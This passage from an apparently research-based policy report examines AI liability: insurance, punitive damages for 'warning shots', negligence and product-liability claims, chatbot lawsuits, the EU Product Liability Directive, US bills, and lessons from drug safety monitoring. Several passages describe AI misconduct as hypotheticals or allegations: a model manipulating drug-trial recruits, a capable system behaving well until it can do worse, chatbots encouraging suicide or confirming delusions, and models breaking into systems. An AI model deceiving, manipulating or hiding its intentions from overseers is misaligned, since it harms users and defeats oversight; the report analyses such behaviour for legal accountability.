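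Its effect on safety is harder to judge. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the results. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members and relies largely on peer pressure. They also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which accepts only members of the institute. Trout reports that critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold and gives insurers much of the credit. But the federal regulator could revoke an operator's licence throughout this period, and the operator of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance when the accident happened.

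Operators began to police one another only after the accident, even though the shared layer should have given each of them a reason to do so earlier. Trout suggests this was because operators pay into the layer only after a disaster. An unlikely future payment for someone else's accident is easy to ignore.

Weil objects to the cap, arguing that it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters. In the table's example, a $20 billion cap would lead even a developer with $200 billion to choose the advanced regime over the comprehensive one. Weil also thinks the comparison with nuclear power is misleading, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make frontier AI safe.

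### Punitive damages after smaller harms

Weil's own remedy is to collect the money before a catastrophe happens. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial struggles to recruit people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the case also shows that the system will deceive people to reach a goal, which in other circumstances could lead to a catastrophe. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that risk.

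The remedy depends on how many of these smaller harms, or warning shots, occur for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000 for every $200 billion catastrophe, punitive damages of $200 million per warning shot would make the developer pay for the full risk. The developer would expect ten warning shots and $2 billion in punitive damages a year under the basic regime, and one warning shot and $200 million under the comprehensive regime, so it would choose the comprehensive regime.

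If there were only ten warning shots per catastrophe, each award would have to be $20 billion, which a developer with $5 billion could not pay. It could pay in full only if there were at least 40. If victims sued and won only 30 per cent of the time, each award would have to be larger, and the developer could pay in full only if there were at least 134 warning shots. Weil recognises this limit and suggests that regulators may need to approve models before release if warning shots are rare.

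The remedy also depends on the assumption that measures that prevent warning shots prevent catastrophes in the same proportion. A developer could train a model to avoid small, visible deceptions without making it safer where the stakes are high. Weil raises a related danger, that a more capable system might behave well until it could do something much worse. The most dangerous system would then produce few warning shots, and its developer would pay little in damages.

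Existing law presents further obstacles. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety, so a developer that had taken every known precaution would usually escape them. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the victims of the drug trial received $5 million, an extra $200 million would be 40 times as much. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, and experts disagree about that chance. Weil wants safety researchers to develop methods for estimating it.

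### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could cover damages that a developer cannot pay, in exchange for a yearly premium. A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, because most of the benefit would go to victims it could not otherwise compensate. The law would therefore have to require it.

The outcome then depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the developer in the table, which already stands to lose $5 billion, must also buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer charges a premium equal to its expected claims.

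| Safety regime | Developer's total if the premium follows risk | Developer's total if the premium is $200 million regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $260 million | $260 million |
| Advanced | $175 million | $275 million |
| Comprehensive | $225 million | $405 million |

The developer moves to the advanced regime if its premium depends on its risk, but stays with the basic one if the premium is the same whatever it does. For a smaller harm that the policy covers in full, a fixed premium would be worse than no insurance, because the developer would lose nothing if the harm occurred.

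The history of cyber insurance suggests that premiums may not follow risk. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help this market grow, hoping that insurers would encourage good security practices by charging less to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, report that most insurers instead based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many premiums.

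In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do no better with AI. Insurers would have few past losses to study, the technology changes quickly, and most insurers lack the staff to examine a model. Schwarcz and Wolff add that competition pushes insurers to keep their checks light to avoid losing customers. Insurers may also find it cheaper to reduce liability than to reduce harm. After a cyberattack, for example, the lawyers insurers supply sometimes prefer that investigators not record which safeguards were in place, because victims could use that information in court.

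Trout, who works at a company that sells AI insurance, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on some basic controls, such as a second proof of identity at log-in. Trout also argues that crude premiums still do some good, because they rise as a company grows and so discourage it from expanding too fast. Such premiums may slow a developer down, but they give it no reason to choose a safer regime.

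### When insurers do reduce risk

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), a study of underground fuel tanks, provides evidence that premiums can change behaviour. Some US states ran public funds that paid to clean up leaks without charging more for riskier tanks. When one state closed its fund, owners had to turn to private insurers, which did charge more for riskier tanks. Leaks became less frequent than they would have been under the public fund.

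The setting was favourable, however, because there were many tanks, they leaked often enough to provide data, and insurers could easily check a tank's age and construction. The study shows that premiums work when insurers can measure the risk, but not that insurers can measure the risk from a frontier model.

Trout surveys a wide range of other research and concludes that insurers reduce risk most when they have a few large customers, could lose a great deal on a single policy, and specialise in one industry. They also reduce it more when they face little competition, because a rival is then less likely to take a customer whose safety they have paid to improve. The nuclear insurers meet all these conditions and most cyber insurers meet few, which may explain much of the disagreement with Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout also reports that insurance sometimes made companies less careful about frequent,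 minor pollution.

Insurance also affects the choice between negligence and strict liability. Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence applies to a developer that risks its own limited assets. Trout prefers strict liability when an insurer pays. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping its customers win lawsuits, and an insurer that covers the whole industry has little reason to fund research that might raise the standard of reasonable care. Strict liability leaves less to dispute in court, so an insurer can save more by preventing harm than by fighting lawsuits. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* objects that wider strict liability would make compensating victims through insurance much more expensive.

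Trout's proposal is meant to reproduce the nuclear conditions. Only the few leading developers would have to insure, each with at least about $2 billion of cover, and only against specified catastrophes. They could not use a captive, an insurance company that a developer owns and that insures only that developer. Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual insurer. The government would threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer if the developers did not.

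In the table's example, $2 billion of cover would raise the amount at stake from $5 billion to $7 billion, just below the $8 billion needed for the developer to choose the advanced regime. If premiums only matched expected claims, most of the benefit would therefore have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, and the developer would adopt the advanced regime if the insurer halved the premium for doing so. But the insurers also suggested that developers could not find cover for a requirement much above $500 million without government intervention.

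### Which AI risks insurers cover

In late 2025 and early 2026, insurers were more willing to cover common AI failures than disasters. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 assessment that found generative AI failed three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable, and strained five more. The most serious failure was that insurers could not see which models their customers used or whether safeguards existed.

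| Risk | Position of insurers |
|---|---|
| Invented facts, faulty advice, copyright claims | Brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of them, but more insurers were writing exclusions for AI. |
| Failures of AI products sold to businesses | Start-ups and established companies such as Munich Re offered dedicated policies for small and medium losses. |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to price these fairly well, because crashes are visible and frequent. |
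| Multibillion-dollar lawsuits against developers | OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover. |
| Failure of critical infrastructure, nuclear or radiological harm, war-like acts | Existing policies almost certainly excluded them. |

Some policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers may be covering risks they have not charged for. Trout warns that they could withdraw suddenly after a large loss, as they did from terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Many lenders required terrorism cover, and major construction projects stopped until the government supported the market.

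### A government backstop

Under a backstop, the government would pay for damage above what developers and insurers can cover. Victims could then collect after a disaster that bankrupted the developer, and private insurers might sell more cover because they would know their maximum loss. Trout argues that government support had this effect on nuclear and terrorism insurance. Insurers have also asked for a backstop for catastrophic cyberattacks, but Schwarcz and Wolff note that it is unclear which attacks the government would count as catastrophic or what it would ask of insurers in return.

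The main objection is that a developer will take less care if it expects the public to pay. A government may create this expectation without a formal promise, because it is unlikely to abandon disaster victims or let an important industry collapse. The terms of a formal scheme therefore matter. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, raises most of its money through a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout regards such funds as reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

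A government could instead charge according to risk. If the developer had $5 billion of its own and $20 billion of insurance, the government would cover the remaining $175 billion. The risk-based charge would be $1.75 billion a year under the basic regime and $175 million a year under the comprehensive one. If the private insurer's premium also followed risk, the developer's totals would match society's, and it would choose the comprehensive regime.

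Governments have found such charges hard to set. The US flood insurance programme has had trouble with pricing, and the terrorism and nuclear schemes charged essentially flat rates. Estimates of rare risks can also be far off. In the 1970s, the latest government report estimated that a serious nuclear incident would happen about once in every 20,000 years of a reactor's operation. Nuclear insurers expected one about every 400 years, which proved roughly right. If a government underestimated the AI developer's risk by the same factor of 50, it would charge $35 million for the basic regime instead of $1.75 billion, and the developer would have no reason to choose the comprehensive one.

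## Claims for AI harm in courts and statutes

In the earlier calculations, *q* stood for the chance that victims sue and win. To win a claim for harm from a general-purpose model, a claimant normally has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty or supplied a defective product, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. If a claimant had a 70 per cent chance of proving each of these four things, and the chances were independent, the chance of winning would be only 24 per cent.

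### From duty to damage

Duty is usually the easiest element of a negligence claim to establish when a model could physically hurt someone. American courts generally require people to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and this duty can extend to other people's crimes. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer that carelessly stores a dangerous model could be liable on the same basis, although courts sometimes make exceptions for criminal misuse.

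Breach is harder to prove because most of the evidence is inside the company. A claimant who gets past the early stages of a lawsuit can demand internal documents, and Ramakrishnan expects that a model's outrageous behaviour will usually lead to enough evidence of carelessness. But the search is expensive, which lowers settlements and deters some claimants from suing. Expert witnesses are also scarce, because many independent testers used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to their models.

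A claimant may instead try to prove that the model was a defective product. No state's courts have clearly settled whether software counts as a product, though some recent decisions have treated apps as products. California's standard jury instruction on design defects favours claimants. Once they show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

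The same instruction asks jurors to consider a safer alternative design, which is awkward for an AI model because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that developers find by automated trial and error. Jurors can judge a model's standing instructions as part of its design, but failing to test the model or to notice that a customer is misusing it is a fault in the company's procedures. Negligence covers such failures directly, so it is the form of liability closest to a continuing duty to monitor.

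To prove causation in a negligence case, the claimant must show that both the model and the developer's carelessness contributed to the harm. If a developer skipped a safety test and its model later gave dangerous advice, the claimant would have to show that the test would have led the developer to fix or withhold the model. Weil considers this a serious obstacle because nobody can trace the connection between the carelessness and the harm through the model's inner workings.

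Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

That helps less if nobody knows which model was involved. When attackers download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no logs of what they did. Courts have occasionally allowed claims despite a similar problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had been harmed by a drug their mothers took during pregnancy but could not tell which company had made the pills. California's highest court let them claim damages from the drug's makers according to market share. But those companies had all sold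 the same drug, whereas AI models differ in what they can do and how well their developers safeguard them.

Even a claimant who proves all this may not recover, because negligence law mainly compensates physical injury and property damage. It covers financial loss or emotional distress on their own only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole". A customer can sue a human salesperson for fraud, but if a careless developer's model defrauds the customer, perhaps nobody is liable. The emptied bank accounts in the earlier example could fall into this gap, as could the cost of investigating a model that repeatedly entered a company's database without damaging anything.

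To close the gap, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts require developers to take care not to release models whose conduct would be a crime or a deliberate civil wrong, such as fraud, if a person did it. A broader duty to prevent financial loss would go too far, because someone who taught a teenager to code could be sued if the teenager committed online fraud. New York's highest court took a step toward the narrower duty in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), when it let a claim proceed against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who had defrauded an outsider.

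### A malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan also proposes a rule that would make breach easier to prove. If a claimant showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned, the jury could, but would not have to, find the developer negligent without expert testimony or any other evidence of carelessness. The developer could still show that it had taken reasonable care, and in a stronger version of the rule it would lose unless it proved this.

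Courts already allow a similar inference under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a patient leaves surgery with a sponge inside, jurors can infer that someone was careless, because this rarely happens otherwise. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly fail.

Under the proposal, courts could define a malfunction in several ways:

- The model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate civil wrong if a person did it.
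- It violated a clear expectation of safety held by users or other people.
- It acted against the developer's own specific intentions, or against intentions that a careful developer would have had.

The last part of the third definition matters because a developer could otherwise protect itself by never writing down how its model should behave.

A chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide would meet any of these definitions, and so would a model that broke into banks on its own. A chatbot that gave a doctor a plausible but mistaken diagnosis probably would not, since careful doctors make such mistakes too. The rule would therefore increase *q* for the most alarming failures without making developers pay for every error a useful tool makes. It also partly answers Weil's concern about emergent behaviour, because the victim could reach a jury without naming the precaution the developer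 should have taken, though the victim would still need to prove causation.

### Models that never leave the company

Product liability applies to products that a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that keeps a model for its own use and has it promote the company's other chatbots on message boards. The model confirms one reader's delusions about his brother, and the reader attacks the brother. The developer has not sold or distributed the model, so the brother has no product liability claim, even if courts consider AI models products. He could still sue for negligence.

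The same gap exists if someone steals a model, or if a developer lends one to an outside tester who turns out to be untrustworthy. It almost certainly also exists if a developer publishes a model's weights with no commercial motive.

Developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, so some of the most serious risks may come from internal use. Ramakrishnan counts the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as a case of harm from an internally deployed model. Product liability would be a poor basis for a claim over that breach. Courts could extend it to models that developers use internally or give away, but because it holds everyone in the chain of distribution liable, a hobbyist who built a free app on a free model might then have to pay for the model's faults.

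### Chatbot deaths and injuries

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major injury lawsuit over a chatbot built on a general-purpose model. After her 14-year-old son died by suicide, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia* to continue. The judge held that the chatbot app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not decide whether the design was defective. No jury decided that either, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones.

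The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy filed in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and that OpenAI had designed it to please users at the expense of their safety. In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI disputes causation. It alleges that the boy already had a mental illness and that ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help.

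Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on one day in November 2025. In December, the estate of a woman killed by her son also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him. Because she was not the user, the case tests liability to third parties.

The claims have since spread to other kinds of harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by parents who say the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a suit by a man who says bad advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two for users who say ChatGPT drove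 them into psychosis.

A San Francisco court is handling many of these cases together. There were 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from November 2026, describes the families as learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. A verdict would be especially informative because settlements like the one in *Garcia* leave defect and causation undecided.

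### Lawsuits by states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of describing its products as safe without any basis. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

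States that sue over misleading statements avoid some of the difficulties that injured people face. They generally do not have to prove that a statement caused a particular death. The examples in the suits include violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and computer crimes committed by agents. On computer crimes, the states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The states can therefore challenge risky conduct before it causes a disaster. But a company could avoid the main accusation by promising less, without making its models safer.

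### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The groups are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

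The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts prohibit business practices that break other laws. The groups say the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property, such as computer systems, which resembles California's definition of a nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists among the challenged practices the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

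The law lets the groups sue before a catastrophe happens, but only if they have already lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) gives that argument some support, because California's highest court let an association sue over staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy. The groups would still have to persuade a judge that building advanced models is unlawful and that a court should stop a whole industry from doing it. A day after they filed, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

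If plaintiffs won an injunction against AI companies, the judge would have to decide which models it covered and when the companies had made them safe enough to resume. The judge would have less technical help with these decisions than a specialist regulator would.

### What developers changed after being sued

Character.AI and OpenAI both announced safety changes soon after lawsuits, but other pressures were building at the same time.

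| Lawsuit | Change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, October 2024 | Character.AI announced new protections for minors and a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline. | Heavy press coverage of the death |
| Suit by Texas families against Character.AI, 9 December 2024 | Three days later, it described a separate model for teenagers and planned parental controls. | Texas opened an investigation of the company that day. |
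| *Raine*, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI announced parental controls a week later and launched them on 29 September. | On 25 August, 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about harm to children. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry on 11 September. |
| Several suits against Character.AI under way by October 2025 | It announced on 29 October that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. | California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and US senators had proposed banning them for minors. |

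The timing suggests that lawsuits had some effect, most clearly in *Raine*, where the new controls addressed the kind of harm the parents had alleged. But timing alone does not establish how much of the change the lawsuits caused. Character.AI published its first set of changes within a day of the *Garcia* suit, so it had probably begun work on them earlier, perhaps because it expected legal trouble. Its October 2025 announcement referred to news reports and questions from regulators.

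Meta, by comparison, restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025 after a Reuters investigation and a senator's inquiry, not after a lawsuit over a death. Publicity and the threat of regulation can evidently prompt similar changes. Internal documents showing why each company acted would be much better evidence than the dates.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

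The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or reaches the user over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must have it in national law.

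Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive helps them in two ways. If they present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
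- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

The third presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule but is stronger, because a court must apply it and the company must then disprove the defect. Courts also presume causation when a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

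The Directive also covers defects that arise after release. A maker can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the maker still controls the product. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps this control as long as customers use the model. Courts deciding whether a product is defective also consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. These rules give developers a reason to monitor and repair their models even if no regulator orders them to.

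The Directive has important limits for rare severe failures. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It excludes purely financial losses and property used only for work. The banks in the earlier example couldn't claim, and their customers probably couldn't recover stolen deposits.

A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, unless the member state removes that defence. Developers could use this defence for emergent behaviour that no known test would have revealed. However, the Directive no longer lets member states cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, as the old rules did. That would matter in a disaster with many casualties, if the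 developer could pay.

Models used only inside a company may be covered, because "putting into service" includes the first commercial use of a product in the EU even if nobody has sold it. A developer that used its own model for business in Europe might be liable, but one that used it only in California probably would not be.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran sees both measures as official recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in gathering evidence. Each country's own rules therefore still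 govern claims based on fault, including many claims for losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes.

### Bills that would expand liability

US lawmakers have mostly expanded liability in small steps. A 2025 California law bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously, and another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create a federal right to sue AI developers based on product liability.

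The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 goes much further. Under the proposal, which Tsalidis presents, a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- at least $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill would apply only to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Start-ups, universities and businesses that only use these models would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Both victims and state attorneys general could sue.

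Its supporters argue that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few laboratories hold the evidence. Like Weil, they compare frontier AI with blasting. They also want developers to make models safe before release. In the bank example, days of stopped payments could count as disruption of critical infrastructure, but victims would still have to show whose model caused the disruption.

The bill could be broader than its title suggests. Its thresholds apply to a single event or to any 12-month period, so 100 separate deaths linked to one chatbot in a year might count as a catastrophe. Developers would then face strict liability for frequent harms as well as rare ones.

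### Bills that would limit liability

Other proposals would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield them from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products and make a mistake. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and where it fails. Lummis argues that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give, and that they can judge a tool only if its maker is open about its limits. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models.

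The policy writer Dean Ball makes a wider case for limits on liability in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Ball points out that covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media all developed with some protection from liability, and fears that lawsuits could halt the growth that software has brought. Judges and juries created much of modern product liability without a vote by any legislature, so developers cannot easily predict what they will owe. Ball considers several alternatives, including protection for companies that follow recognised safety standards and a system in which AI agents negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its business customers.

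A contract of this kind works best when everyone at risk has signed it. Ball proposes that the contracts also compensate bystanders, but says the scheme would not suit a catastrophe such as an accidental pandemic. Ball also doubts that liability alone does much to prevent disasters, because managers tend to disregard such extreme costs. That is a stronger reason to add other safeguards for catastrophic risks than to remove liability for the everyday injuries that courts are now considering.

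### How far the claims reach

No one in these cases has sought damages for a rare severe failure. Most of the harms involve one user at a time, and the alleged problems, such as encouraging suicide or confirming delusions, have recurred often enough for lawyers to find a pattern. The damages could be large, but not more than OpenAI or Google could expect to pay. The nonprofits' suit does target rare severe failures, but it seeks an order to stop rather than compensation.

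Rulings in the chatbot cases could still affect a later claim over a disaster, particularly if they settle whether a model is a product or how much evidence a developer must hand over. They will be less helpful on causation, because most chatbot cases have a transcript of what the model told the user. After an epidemic or a blackout, investigators might have no record connecting the damage to a particular model.

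## What monitoring after release can detect: evidence from medicines

The longest record of continuing duties comes from medicines. Companies test a new drug on people before a regulator approves it, but these trials are too small to reveal rare harms, so the company and the regulator must both keep watching for harm as long as the drug is on sale.

If nobody in a trial of *n* people suffers a particular harm, statisticians put the 95 per cent upper bound on its true rate at about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. It holds because, if a harm affects a fraction *p* of users, the chance that *n* users all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, and the drug would then cause liver failure in about 1,000 of its first million users.

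Most of the trials that support US approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Even if 1,000 people take the drug and none has a particular harm, the upper bound on its rate is still 1 in 333, and a harm that takes a year to develop will not appear in a six-month trial. The bound also assumes that investigators would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a trial with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

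Companies can lower the bound by running bigger trials, at great expense. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a US vaccine against a stomach virus, withdrew it because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. The makers of the two vaccines that replaced it each tested theirs on more than 60,000 infants, about half of whom received the vaccine. By the rule of three, vaccinating 30,000 infants gives a bound of 1 in 10,000, while a bound of 1 in a million would require vaccinating three million.

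The rule applies to harms that hardly ever happen without the drug. When a drug makes a common illness more common, researchers have to compare people who take it with people who do not. Suppose 1 per cent of patients would have a heart attack without the drug and 1.5 per cent would have one with it. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

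### How pharmacovigilance works

Pharmacovigilance is the continuing collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines already on the market. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines.

1. Doctors, pharmacists and patients voluntarily report suspected reactions. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe the FDA's MedWatch programme as one main system with different formats for different kinds of reporter.
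2. Makers must pass on the reports they receive. They have 15 days if a reaction is serious and the drug's label does not mention it.
3. Analysts search the accumulated reports for reactions that appear unusually often with one drug. They call such a pattern a signal, which is a reason to investigate and not proof that the drug is to blame.
4. Researchers test signals in the health records of millions of patients, which also cover people who never took the drug.
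5. The FDA can then warn doctors, change the label, order a new study or have the drug withdrawn.

The usual tool for the third step is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about one drug, of which 20 mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 200 mention it. Liver failure appears in 2 per cent of the first group and 0.2 per cent of the second, so the ratio is 10. Analysts commonly look further when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases.

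The ratio does not measure risk. It would be 10 whether ten thousand people took the drug or ten million, because nobody reports the patients who had no reaction. The ratio can also be low when the drug does cause liver failure. If the drug also causes a harmless rash, and doctors send in 9,000 reports of it, liver failure falls to 20 of 10,000 reports and the ratio drops to 1. Under-reporting does not necessarily distort the ratio. If doctors report one reaction in ten for every drug and every kind of reaction, all four numbers shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays the same.

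### How much the reports miss

Doctors report fewer than one in ten adverse drug reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94 per cent had not. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85 per cent.

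Even severe reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal reaction in which the skin peels away. Doctors reported 4 per cent of them to the national programme. The paper also cites an Australian hospital that reported 72 per cent of its severe skin reactions, so institutions can do much better than the median reporting rate.

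Regulators can detect a harmful reaction without receiving every report, but under-reporting delays detection. If analysts act on the third report and doctors report 6 per cent of reactions, about 50 patients will have been harmed by then, compared with 20 if doctors report 15 per cent. Drug makers must report reactions, but *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

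Voluntary reports remain useful because they can reveal a reaction nobody thought to look for. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that many signals begin with a clinician who decides that an event might matter. That decision is harder when the reaction resembles ordinary illness than when it is strange.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32 per cent) had been withdrawn for safety reasons, had received a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or had been the subject of a public safety communication. Only three were withdrawn. The first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Actions were about twice as frequent for drugs that the FDA had approved close to its review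 deadline, or through its accelerated route, as for other drugs.

These figures count the problems the FDA found and acted on, so they cannot show how many it missed. They also depend on which actions researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs later had a safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues left out.

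### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against four on naproxen. The published article reported 17 of the 20, because three happened after a cut-off date for counting them. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protects the heart. The trial could not show whether this was right, because it had no placebo group.

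The FDA knew of these results in 2000, but the label did not describe them until April 2002. At the time, the agency could not order a company to change a label, so it had to negotiate the wording. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial of about 2,600 people in which 46 of those taking the drug had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of those taking a placebo. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later studied the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan and estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

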